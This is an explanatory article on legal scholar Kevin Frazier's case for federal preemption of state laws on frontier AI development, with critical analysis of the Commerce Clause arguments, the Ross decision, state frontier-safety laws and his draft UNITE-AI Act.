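# Kevin Frazier on AI regulation, liability and federal preemption of state AI laws

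## Who is Kevin Frazier, and what is the dispute over state AI laws?

Kevin Frazier is an American legal scholar at the University of Texas who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. He thinks Congress alone should govern how companies design, train and release the most capable AI models, and that states should govern how people use AI within their borders. Some states have already passed laws on how models are built, and Frazier wants Congress to override those laws.

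### Career and affiliations

Before graduate school, Frazier worked for Oregon's governor, Kate Brown, lobbied the state legislature for a small nonprofit, and spent time at Google, Verily and Cloudflare, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kevin Frazier* (2025). His personal site, *Kevin Frazier*, dates both his law degree from Berkeley and his master's in public administration from Harvard to 2022. He then clerked for the chief justice of the Montana Supreme Court, taught constitutional and administrative law at St. Thomas University in Florida, and did research with the Institute for Law and AI. He next joined the University of Texas School of Law, where AI Frontiers' *Kevin Frazier* gives his title as "Inaugural AI Innovation and Law Fellow". He now directs the school's AI Innovation and Law Program.

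His affiliations have shifted over the same few years. An older biography, Tech Policy Press' *Kevin Frazier*, lists a 2024 Tarbell Fellowship, a program that supports people writing about AI, and a post as one of the directors of the Center for Law and AI Risk. His newer posts are with groups that worry more about regulation. In February 2026 the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that describes its principles as "individual liberty, limited government, free markets, and peace", made him an adjunct research fellow. He said in the announcement that new technologies could revive the American Dream, provided that "reactionary, heavy-handed regulations" did not discourage entrepreneurs.

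Frazier is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and at the Civitas Institute, a policy institute in Texas. Civitas Institute's *Kevin Frazier* mentions his testimony to Congress on subjects from AI to undersea cables. Stanford Law School's *Kevin Frazier* adds that he regularly advises state and federal policymakers on adopting new technology faster. He takes part in the dispute he studies, and his articles are best read with that in mind.

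### Why AI law fell to the states

The organizers of a February 2026 Harvard event asked whether regulating AI is "the job of Sacramento or Washington" (Berkman Klein Center, *Kevin Frazier*). The US Constitution does not directly settle this. It lists the powers of Congress, including the power to regulate commerce between the states. States don't need a similar list because they hold a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Building codes, medical licensing and most state laws on chatbots or hiring software rest on this power.

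When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law wins, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by stating in a statute that states may not legislate on a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, either because a company could not obey both laws or because Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left the states no room.

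In this debate, a moratorium is a federal ban, for a set period, on states enacting or enforcing certain AI laws. It is an unusual form of preemption because Congress can block state rules for years without writing any of its own. Much of the hostility to the idea comes from the prospect of that gap.

Congress has passed no general statute on AI, so for most purposes no federal law displaces what states do, and state legislators have introduced many bills of their own. Frazier and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the number in the title of a 2025 article for the legal publication *Lawfare*, "1,000 AI Bills: Time for Congress to Get Serious About Preemption". Most bills never become law, so the figure measures legislators' interest better than it measures any burden on companies. The feared result is usually called a patchwork, in which many differing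 state laws apply to the same companies at once. In a survey of predictions for 2026, Frazier expected a flood of state bills with different definitions, standards and mandates to push Washington into acting, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media*.

The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025. People disagree about what to make of Congress's inaction since then. Members may have chosen to leave AI regulation to the states, which would give state laws a kind of permission, or Congress may be too divided to legislate, in which case we can infer very little from its inaction about who should regulate AI.

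### A change of mind

Frazier has not always favored limiting state regulation of AI. In *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, written while Congress was weighing the moratorium, he recalls once thinking that the main task of AI regulation was to reduce the small chance of a catastrophe. He expresses a similar concern in an essay for the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, complaining that regulators "have failed to heed calls for safeguards against potentially destructive technologies". By mid-2025 he mainly feared that society would miss out on benefits already within reach, and he was calling for a "federal-first" approach that would stop states from adopting the strict safety measures he might once have backed.

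He gives three reasons. First, at a Meta summit on open-source AI, he learned of neurosurgeons who had used AI to restore a paralyzed woman's voice, and of materials researchers who could use it to make some predictions 10,000 times faster. Second, he had read the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and others on technological diffusion, the spread of a technology through a whole society. They argue that the country that spreads a technology first gains more than the country that invents it, so public fear of AI puts a country at a disadvantage. Third, he had come to blame his own profession, law, for building many of the procedural barriers that now slow housing and public transit. He argues that AI safety bills with vague "reasonableness" standards and annual audits would create more of the same work for lawyers.

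The Meta examples show that AI can be very useful, but not that any state safety law would have stopped the surgeons or the materials researchers. The company that hosted the summit also had a stake in the stories told there. The point about diffusion is stronger, though it doesn't settle whether safety rules slow adoption or make people more willing to adopt AI.

Frazier considers the objection that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies strong rules if the harm is large enough. He replies that the rules also do harm, which is certain and immediate, while the harms they address are speculative. His example is a child who dies of a disease that AI-assisted research could have cured. But this example is also speculative, because it assumes that AI would have found the cure in time and that a safety law would have delayed it. Frazier is right that delay does harm, but he has not shown that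 the harm from rules is certain while the harm from AI is speculative.

### Scaling Laws

Frazier now shares much of his thinking with the public through a podcast, *Scaling Laws*. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025) announced it in *Lawfare Presents* on July 2, 2025, as a joint project of *Lawfare* and the University of Texas School of Law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, former Justice Department lawyer and *Lawfare*'s research director, was Frazier's co-host from the start. The podcast is named after an AI research term for the regular way models improve as developers add data and computing power.

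Frazier and Rozenshtein hosted the first episode of *Scaling Laws*, on the defeat of the moratorium, with Thierer and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as guests. They discussed the proposal's confusing wording, the procedural hurdles it met, and whether Congress's failure to act was a breakdown or a deliberate choice (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025). The panel was not evenly balanced, since three of the four speakers had already argued in print for some form of preemption. The show notes, reproduced on Audible, list the article by Frazier and Thierer and another by Rozenshtein and the policy writer Dean Ball, titled "Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation".

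The show's range has widened since. In October 2025 the California state senator Scott Wiener came on *Scaling Laws* to discuss Senate Bill 53, the state's law on frontier models, according to an episode list for the Lawfare show. In the fall of 2026 Frazier took the show around American universities. Lawfare's feed for those months lists episodes with the Georgia Democrat Stacey Abrams, a North Dakota Supreme Court justice who thinks about how courts should use AI, and Oregon's chief AI officer, who talked with Frazier about the limits of a state's expertise and buying power.

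The most telling guest is Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored that state's frontier safety law, the kind of law Frazier thinks states should not pass. Bores then ran for Congress largely on AI policy and lost the Democratic primary. After his loss, Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed how to divide authority over AI between the states and Washington. By late September, *Lawfare* was calling Bores a co-host in the notes to Purser's episode of *Lawfare Daily* (2026).

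Frazier also uses the show to test ideas with people who have direct experience of them. In an August 2026 episode of *Scaling Laws*, he and guest co-host Kate Klonick, a law professor, asked whether AI companies could use something like Meta's Oversight Board, a group of 20 outside experts who review what Meta leaves up or takes down on its platforms (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). Kenji Yoshino, a board member and constitutional scholar at New York University, explained that Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, more than 200 so far, but only has to respond to its 300 or more recommendations. Yoshino still thought the recommendations had mattered more, and said that Meta had accepted over 75% of them by the board's own count.

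Frazier doubted that this would carry over easily. It is often simple to decide whether a post breaks the rules, but deciding whether a company should build an agent that would replace 10,000 jobs in three days, an example he admitted was exaggerated, takes knowledge, time and money that few overseers have. He wondered whether AI would need one board for the whole industry, or five, or 15. He also thought it was early to say, since "we're still at the national anthem of this ballgame" and only 3.3% of Americans pay for an AI subscription. (That figure excludes people who use only free versions.) Yoshino worried about companies' motives. Meta set up its board during a crisis, and Yoshino expected AI companies to wait for one too. Klonick had seen the same thing among Meta's rivals, several of which considered a board and decided that their reputations did not require one. If they are right,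 companies that are left to volunteer for oversight will tend to do so only after harm has occurred.

### Lawyers, law schools and the AI labs

Frazier wrote about the failings of the legal profession before preemption became his main subject. *A Different Alignment Problem* (Frazier, 2024), an article in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law*, takes its title from the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its subtitle applies the idea to "Outdated Legal Institutions and Practices".

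In the December 2023 essay *Updating the Legal Profession for the Age of AI*, Frazier argues that the rule of law needs clear public rules that people can know in advance, while AI advances at unpredictable times and with unpredictable effects. In Frazier's view, generalist lawyers and judges cannot keep up, and small steps such as the California bar's interim guidelines on generative AI will not close the gap. Frazier would have law students spend their whole third year on one other discipline. Lawyers who litigate, lobby or regulate in a technical field would train in it and pass a test every year. Courts would have science advisers or special masters (outside experts a judge appoints to help with a case).

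The scholar Sheila Jasanoff had objected to science advisers on the ground that the technical evidence reaching a court is often poor to begin with. Frazier answers that a partial repair is still worth making. That is partly fair, but an adviser with bad evidence may only make a court more confident in a wrong answer. As proof that the legal profession can change, Frazier cites the response to Watergate, when law schools revised their courses and bar examiners added questions on ethics. Those reforms required much less of working lawyers than a yearly technical exam would.

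In a later essay, Reason's *Legal Education Has Lost Its Way*, Frazier goes further and proposes splitting legal education into two tracks. One would train practicing attorneys to serve the millions of Americans who cannot afford a lawyer, and the other would train "legal architects" to redesign outdated law. Future practitioners would read what the Supreme Court has said about equal protection, while architects would study what equality under law ought to mean, without being constrained by case law. Frazier cites as a precedent Karl Llewellyn's 1935 complaint that law schools taught as though there were only one kind of lawyer. TaxProf Blog's *Has Legal Education Lost Its Way?* (2026) passed the idea on to law teachers as "food for thought".

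The proposal barely addresses price. Training attorneys better does not lower their fees, and people go without lawyers largely because of those fees. Frazier has looked to technology for part of the answer. In *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026) discussed how AI might make up for the shortage of attorneys in rural areas. The essay says that lawyers smother entrepreneurs with rules, but also that current antitrust law fails to check how Big Tech entrenches its power, so Frazier is not simply a friend of industry.

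*Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), by Frazier and the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, returns to that concern with concentrated power. They call the growing concentration of AI expertise inside a few companies the "Silicon Tower." People at the labs work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. Frazier and Chandar note that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. Both have friends and colleagues who have left university posts, and they fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

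Other reporting from 2026 also shows leading academics moving to AI companies. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, and describes worries that company backing can distort research. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, also voiced concern in The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026), with two of the school's professors away for the year. These prominent cases don't show how many scholars have left, and some may return.

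The problem affects Frazier's main argument because, if Congress alone is to govern how companies build frontier models, it will need advice from people who understand those models and do not work for those companies.

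## Why does Frazier say states may not regulate how AI models are built?

Frazier thinks the Constitution already bars states from setting rules for training and releasing frontier models, no matter how sensible the rules are or how long Congress waits to write its own. This goes further than saying that Congress should preempt state law, which almost everyone agrees it could do. If he is right, judges could strike down state laws on frontier models without any new statute.

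### The argument Frazier made to Congress

Frazier argues that the founders put the federal government in sole charge of matters on which national stability depends, and that frontier AI is one of them. He made this case in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), his written testimony for a September 2025 House Judiciary subcommittee hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" He says the founders were responding to problems under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, when states pursued clashing policies on trade and money. He includes frontier AI partly because AI has made it easier to build biological weapons while defenses have lagged. He also says a state gains no authority over such a matter just because Congress has not acted.

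Much of Frazier's argument depends on whether the federal role is exclusive. In *Who Regulates AI?*, an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, he described two readings of the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. On the first reading, only Congress has this power. On the second, states may also regulate that trade until Congress steps in, as long as they break no other constitutional rule. Frazier told his hosts that choosing between them was "very tricky", but his testimony assumes the first, which favors his argument.

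He then argues that a state's authority ends at its border, and that large states have no more authority than small ones. Virginia held about a fifth of the population at the founding, but had no more right to steer national affairs than Delaware. Frazier also recalls that New York angered its neighbors by charging a fee on every vessel that passed through its waters. He thinks California, with one of the world's largest economies, could now impose its preferences on other Americans in a similar way. The comparison is loose, because New York was making money from its neighbors' trade, which a safety rule does not do.

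His last principle is consent. Texans cannot vote out a California legislator, so Frazier thinks they should not have to live with that legislator's choices about AI. He admits that California's vehicle emissions rules already affect people elsewhere, but says AI is different because flawed state laws could delay "the greatest driver of human flourishing we've yet to develop". This argument rests on the stakes, and high stakes also give Californians a reason to protect themselves. Texans do have some recourse, since their members of Congress can vote to override California's law.

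Frazier bases his distinction between development and use on these principles. He would let states police unfair and deceptive practices, set standards for what their own agencies buy, and require disclosure "in particular contexts". He also urges them to review their laws after passing them and to add sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

### One model for every state

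The argument rests partly on the claim that companies cannot train a separate model for each state. Frazier told the subcommittee that labs cannot afford 50 training runs, each of which may last months and use enormous amounts of data and computing power. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he writes that training even two models, one for the Bay Area and another for everyone else, would be a billion-dollar undertaking. He compares a state training rule to letting California redesign the engine of every American car. A state rule on use is more like a speed limit, which applies only while a driver is in that state.

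Frazier is right that a lab will not train 50 frontier models, but it can obey many state laws with one model if that model meets the strictest of them. It would need a second model only if two states imposed requirements that no single model could meet. Frazier warns in his testimony of "contradictory and vague laws" but does not identify two training rules that conflict. Companies also shape much of a model's behavior after training, with filters and instructions that they can vary by a user's location.

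The remaining worry is that the strictest state will decide for everyone. Frazier made this point to the magazine *Governing* in December 2025. As University of Texas School of Law's *Faculty in the Media* summarizes it, companies lack the resources to tailor their products to every state, so one state's rules on training and evaluation effectively become the standard everywhere. That fairly describes what would happen under a real training rule. Whether the Constitution forbids it is a separate question, and the Supreme Court considered a similar one in 2023.

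### What the Supreme Court decided about pork

Courts have long read the Commerce Clause as limiting some state laws that burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers have often used this doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, to challenge state laws that in purpose or effect govern conduct outside the state (extraterritorial regulation).

In 2018 about 63% of California voters backed Proposition 12. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept with too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell first on businesses elsewhere. Pork producers estimated that their farm costs would rise by 9.2%. Two industry groups sued and lost at the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

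The producers conceded that California treated its own farmers no better than anyone else's. This weakened their case, because the dormant Commerce Clause mainly stops states from favoring local businesses. They asked instead for an "almost per se" rule, a nearly automatic ban on state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) reports that all nine Justices refused. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that "many (maybe most)" state laws, including tax, environmental and libel laws, affect behavior elsewhere. The producers had relied on three older cases about milk, liquor and beer prices. Gorsuch read these as cases about states that tried to take away outside sellers' competitive advantages.

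The producers' fallback argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case that lets courts strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost on this too, but the Justices disagreed about why. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. A producer could give every pig more room, keep California's pork separate, or stop selling there.

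### Are AI models different from pigs?

Frazier argues that *Ross* does not protect state rules on AI development. "A pig is a pig", he told Congress, but a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from a model trained to meet another's. Farmers can build new pens for only the pigs whose meat is going to California, while a lab that changes how it trains a model changes the product for everyone.

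The distinction is real, but it does little to support Frazier's claim about borders. The Court rejected the "almost per se" rule because so many ordinary state laws have effects elsewhere, not because pork is easy to separate, and that reasoning covers AI as well as pork. Legal commentators read the decision broadly. Brannon Denning subtitled his review of the case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), "Extraterritoriality Is Dead, Long Live the Dormant Commerce Clause", and a writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, concluded that the Court had "pretty squarely" rejected this kind of judicial review.

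Frazier's distinction is more useful under *Pike*. Only four Justices joined the part of the opinion on burden, which includes the passage about keeping California's pork separate. Five Justices (Barrett, Chief Justice John Roberts and the three who joined Roberts's opinion) thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, even though sellers can separate pork. A lab that could show it had no way to separate its product would have a better claim than the producers did. It would still have to show that the burden clearly outweighed the law's benefits, and a state could cite its residents' safety as well as their moral views.

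Goldsmith and Volokh (2023), in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, are less encouraging for the labs. They argue that the clause does not protect a company's preference for selling one product nationwide, and that *Ross* extends this rule to goods moving between states. But they were writing about online content, and they stress that internet companies can already tell where users are and adjust what those users see. A lab can block users in a state or filter what they see, but it cannot retrain a model for them, so part of Goldsmith and Volokh's reasoning does not apply to training rules.

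A state law would also be on weaker ground if it tried to regulate every lab in the country, including labs that offered nothing to the state's residents. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished Proposition 12, which covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California, from an Illinois securities law in an earlier case, which directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, told Frazier in their interview that several California bills had no limit like Proposition 12's in their text.

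Besides the Commerce Clause, Frazier cites the Import-Export, Privileges and Immunities, and Full Faith and Credit Clauses in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, an August 2025 essay in The Regulatory Review. He concedes there that the basis for the ban on extraterritorial laws "remain[s] unsettled". Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Ross* that laws like Proposition 12 may raise questions under the same three clauses, according to the Federalist Society, but no other Justice joined his opinion.

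In the a16z interview, Frazier preferred another basis, the Guarantee Clause, which requires the United States to guarantee every state a republican form of government. This is probably his weakest legal argument, because a California law on AI leaves Texas with the same elected government, and courts have mostly refused to decide cases under the clause. Frazier answers the point about courts by citing an exchange between James Madison and Thomas Jefferson. Madison wanted Congress to be able to veto any state law, and by Frazier's account Jefferson replied that perhaps one state law in a hundred would affect the nation and that courts could deal with those. The exchange may show that the founders expected judges to police the states, but not that the Guarantee Clause requires judges to do so.

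### The frontier laws, bill by bill

The four state bills at the center of the dispute have very different requirements. California's SB 1047, from 2024, came closest to the kind of law Frazier describes. Before training a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, wrote that it would have let California "extraterritorially dictate AI development across the nation" because so many leading models come from there. But states ordinarily have the power to regulate companies working inside their borders. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade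 group CCIA, he objected to its breadth and its poor fit with actual risk.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). In the draft bill, reportable incidents included someone gaining unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and a model causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Frazier sounded unsure about SB 53 in the a16z interview, where he listed it among laws that change how AI develops but added "depending on who you ask".

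He was much more critical of New York's RAISE Act while it was a bill. He and Thierer objected that an outside auditor would inspect every covered lab each year against "extensive and ambiguous" standards. If other states copied the idea, labs would need different auditors to judge them on different measures. In the Regulatory Review essay, Frazier also quoted the bill's sponsor as saying it would help keep "everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe", and took this as an admission that New York was trying to do Congress's job. But New Yorkers are among the people the sponsor wanted to protect, and the older cases that Gorsuch cites in *Ross* let a state punish some out-of-state conduct that causes harm inside the state.

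New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the bill closely into line with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

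New York dropped the yearly audit, but Illinois has since adopted one. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and its audits begin in 2028. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that no other American jurisdiction requires independent third-party audits of AI labs' safety practices. Frazier and Thierer named Illinois in 2025 as one of the states considering measures like SB 1047. The competing auditors they feared will arise only if a second state adopts an audit rule that differs from Illinois's.

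In *Artificial Intelligence in the States* (Law & Liberty, January 2026), Frazier and Antoine Langrée, a student of law and transatlantic affairs, consider which state AI laws were vulnerable. President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Frazier and Langrée compare the laws with quarantines, which courts accept because they apply to people in or entering a community and reduce a known danger there. They call California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both already enacted, "particularly open to challenge" because both regulate labs before a model reaches the state and protect its residents in ways that are "diffuse at best". They do not predict that the states would lose. The essay predates New York's amendment and the Illinois law.

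Neither law fits the argument about training runs very well. Although a lab cannot train a separate model for each state, it can write a separate report for each or add a few pages for Illinois to a single report. Publishing a safety plan may push a company to build its models more carefully, but the company still decides what the plan contains. In his testimony, Frazier also accepts that states may require disclosure in some contexts. He seems to mean what businesses tell their customers, and he does not explain why a state may require that but may not ask a lab how it handles catastrophic risk.

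His argument works better against states that try to stop development altogether. Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). If Florida succeeded, people in every other state would lose access to whatever OpenAI would have built in the meantime, even though they never voted for Florida's attorney general.

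### Small firms and the thousand bills

Frazier also makes a practical argument, which does not depend on how courts rule. He and Thierer counted 1,000 AI bills by early May 2025, almost eight a day, and the vast majority were in the states. Large companies can hire lawyers to keep up with a patchwork of state laws, but startups and open-source developers often cannot. Frazier and Thierer quote Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who warned of "a complex compliance regime" even as he signed his state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told senators that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules.

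Most state AI bills never become law, and their number is a poor measure of how much states are trying to regulate frontier models. Frazier later put the 2025 total at about 1,100. When a16z's Jai Ramaswamy asked what motivated the bills, Frazier said the "vast majority" were narrow and dealt with the local concerns that states are supposed to handle. By his account, then, only a minority of the bills go beyond what he thinks states may regulate.

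The small-firm argument has a similar problem, because small firms would still face most of the 50 state rulebooks after a federal takeover of frontier development. New York's $500 million revenue threshold already excludes startups. The state laws most likely to burden a small company cover hiring tools, chatbots or discrimination, and many of these govern use, which Frazier would mostly leave to the states. A startup could still suffer indirectly if safety rules made the frontier models it builds on more expensive or delayed their release.

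Companies also routinely deal with differing state laws. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that any business operating in several states must learn and follow each one's tax, health, privacy and injury laws. In *Ross*, Gorsuch treated this as a normal consequence of selling in many places. The burden is still real, and Congress can decide that it is too great for AI.

The rules for frontier models have so far been growing more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to publish and follow safety frameworks, both in the three enacted laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Some free-market analysts approve of this approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

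When New York brought its law into line with California's, companies had less to reconcile, which weakens Frazier's complaint about a patchwork. The change also gave California more influence over the rest of the country, which strengthens his complaint about large states. At least one frontier developer seems comfortable with the rules. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal statute and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Under that plan Congress would regulate instead of the states, as Frazier wants, but it would start from the laws he criticized.

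## What would Frazier have Congress and the states do instead?

### The ten-year moratorium

In the spring of 2025, Frazier and Adam Thierer proposed two ways for Congress to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws. Congress could expressly preempt them, or it could declare a "learning period", a pause on new AI rules while lawmakers learned more about the technology. On May 22 the House passed a large budget bill that included something close to both, a ten-year moratorium. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

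Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that, under the moratorium, states could still have passed laws that made AI easier to deploy, and could have applied general laws to AI if those laws treated it like other technology doing a comparable job. They suggested, for example, that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could have strengthened its rules for all automated decision-making in lending. But the moratorium might have barred that law too, because it also covered automated decision systems, which it defined broadly enough to include a lot of software that produces a score. The moratorium also covered uses of AI such as lending, so it went well beyond the limits on states that Frazier usually defends.

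Critics objected that no federal rules would replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had done this before, with good results. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telecommunications business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped them from singling out online commerce for tax. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services.

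Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI draws a different lesson from the airline example in *AI Federalism* (2025). By 1978, governments had decades of experience with air travel, and Congress preempted only a narrow set of rules. States continued to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. A law as broad as the AI moratorium would have preempted nearly every state law about airplanes.

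Supporters had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only 51 votes in the Senate, while most others need 60 to overcome a filibuster. Senators shortened the moratorium to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Why Frazier distrusts early rules

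That September, Frazier published his own proposal, *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025). It starts with the drawbacks of precautionary regulation, meaning rules that lawmakers adopt before they know which harms will occur. Large companies can best afford to comply with such rules, which protects them from new competitors. They also have less reason to pursue inventions that would upset their own business. The public misses out on new tools and cures, and the loss grows over time because each invention builds on earlier ones.

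Frazier also questions the popular idea that states are laboratories for policy, which he traces to Justice Louis Brandeis. A real experiment has a hypothesis, data, analysis and, ideally, replication. Most state laws have none of these, and legislatures seldom repeal them. Frazier gives California's SB 53 some credit for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, but he calls it an outlier.

Frazier is right that legislatures rarely test their laws, though Congress is no better at this than the states. His claims about competition and lost inventions are less well supported, since he names no AI law that has had either effect. Bullock, writing in late 2025, thought worries about state overregulation were as speculative as worries about catastrophic AI, because the state laws then in force put no significant burden on developers. But Bullock agrees with Frazier that early rules can be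 hard to undo.

### The UNITE-AI draft

Frazier proposes a draft statute, the Uniform National Innovation & Technology Enablement for AI Act, or UNITE-AI Act. It turns his distinction between development and use into two legal terms. "AI innovation" covers how companies design and train AI systems and distribute them for general availability, including their decisions about release and licensing. "AI use" covers applying a system to a particular activity within a state, such as teaching, policing, hiring or medical care. Adapting a model for a local purpose counts as use, unless the main effect is to determine what the model offers nationwide.

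For three years, states could not enact or enforce laws on AI innovation that affect interstate commerce or reach beyond their borders. This would stop them from setting training standards, licensing developers, limiting model releases, requiring safety tests or imposing special liability for developing advanced models.

A savings clause, which lists what a statute leaves in place, would protect state laws on how AI is used. States could still ban some police uses of AI or make political advertisers disclose deepfakes. They could also enforce general laws on fraud or civil rights and set standards for the AI they buy. But a state law on AI use would lose this protection if it conflicted with another state's lawful rules. If Texas and California adopted incompatible rules on AI in hiring, each for its own employers, the draft would not settle which state's rules lost protection.

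Many laws affect both development and use. Suppose a state required chatbots to refuse to discuss methods of suicide with children. A company could comply with a filter that works only in that state, or it could retrain the model, which would change the product everywhere. Frazier would have courts ask whether a law mainly addresses local concerns, whether it requires changes to a model's design or training, and how its interstate effects compare with its local benefits. A trivial effect on a model's design would not be enough to invalidate a law. These questions would help in easy cases, but in hard ones judges would have to weigh burdens on other states against benefits at home, which three Justices in *Ross* thought courts could not do in that case.

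The draft's wording makes the problem worse. Its opening findings treat the spread and adoption of AI as part of innovation, and its main clause bars state laws that govern the "diffusion" of AI models. A company could argue that a limit on AI in hospitals slows adoption and is therefore void, even though the draft also lists health care among the uses that states may regulate.

### Waivers and lawsuits

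A state that still wanted to regulate development could apply for a waiver from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. In a ten-part application, the state would have to document a distinct local problem, explain why a narrower measure would not work, and plan how to measure the results. If the law might slow AI development, the state would need "compelling evidence" that its benefits justified the slowdown. The law would have to expire within 18 months, roughly the time Frazier thinks developers take to make a major advance in frontier models.

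Frazier compares this process to the way the Food and Drug Administration oversees clinical trials. The comparison is awkward for him, because it means he rejects precaution for AI models but demands it for AI laws. A state would have to show that its law was likely to do more good than harm before enforcing it, while a lab could release a model without showing the same. Frazier could answer that bad laws are hard to repeal, but some models are also hard to withdraw, especially once a company has let anyone download them.

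The timetable would also cut many experiments short. Suppose a state applies in month 18 of the three-year federal ban. NIST takes public comments for 30 days and then spends 90 days deciding, so the law starts in month 22. Waivers can last up to 18 months, but they all end with the ban in month 36, so the law would run for only 14 months. A state that wanted the full 18 months would have to apply by month 14. Frazier would also set up a commission to advise Congress on what should follow the ban. It could start work as late as month 30, when the law in this example would have produced eight months of evidence.

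Few laws, if any, seem likely to qualify for a waiver. Only laws on development need one, and the state must show that its law would have minimal effects in other states. Yet Frazier's main reason for preemption is that no state can confine rules on development to its own territory. A duty to report accidents might qualify, but a rule on training almost certainly would not. NIST would also have to reject a law that simply duplicated work under way elsewhere, which would prevent the replication that Frazier wants from a good experiment.

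Frazier would let nonresidents challenge a state's law in federal court, because they cannot vote in that state. A Texas company could sue California in Texas, California or Washington, D.C., if a California law directly affected it or was about to. The court could block the law but could not award damages. A winning plaintiff would recover legal fees, but a winning state would recover them only if the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith. A small state might therefore give up a defensible law rather than risk paying a large lab's legal fees.

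### Who would regulate in the meantime?

The draft's biggest gap is in federal regulation. NIST would run the waiver program, advise states and collect data, but the draft expressly denies it any wider power to regulate development. General federal laws would still apply, and Congress could pass new ones at any time. Until it did, only a state with a waiver would have rules written for the development of frontier models. Frazier calls the three years a "moratorium period". He cites AI-assisted biological weapons as a reason for federal control, but his draft gives no federal agency the power to address them.

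When the three years ended, state laws that the act had preempted would not automatically revive, so legislatures would need to pass them again. The draft also bars states from enacting such laws during the ban, so they could not have replacements ready when it ended.

Bullock agrees with Frazier that the federal government should ideally lead on frontier development, because it is largely a matter of interstate commerce. But he thinks Congress should work in the opposite order, first deciding what federal rules it wants and then preempting only state laws on the same subjects. If Congress protected whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, it could preempt state laws that do the same, but it would have no reason to preempt state laws on self-driving cars.

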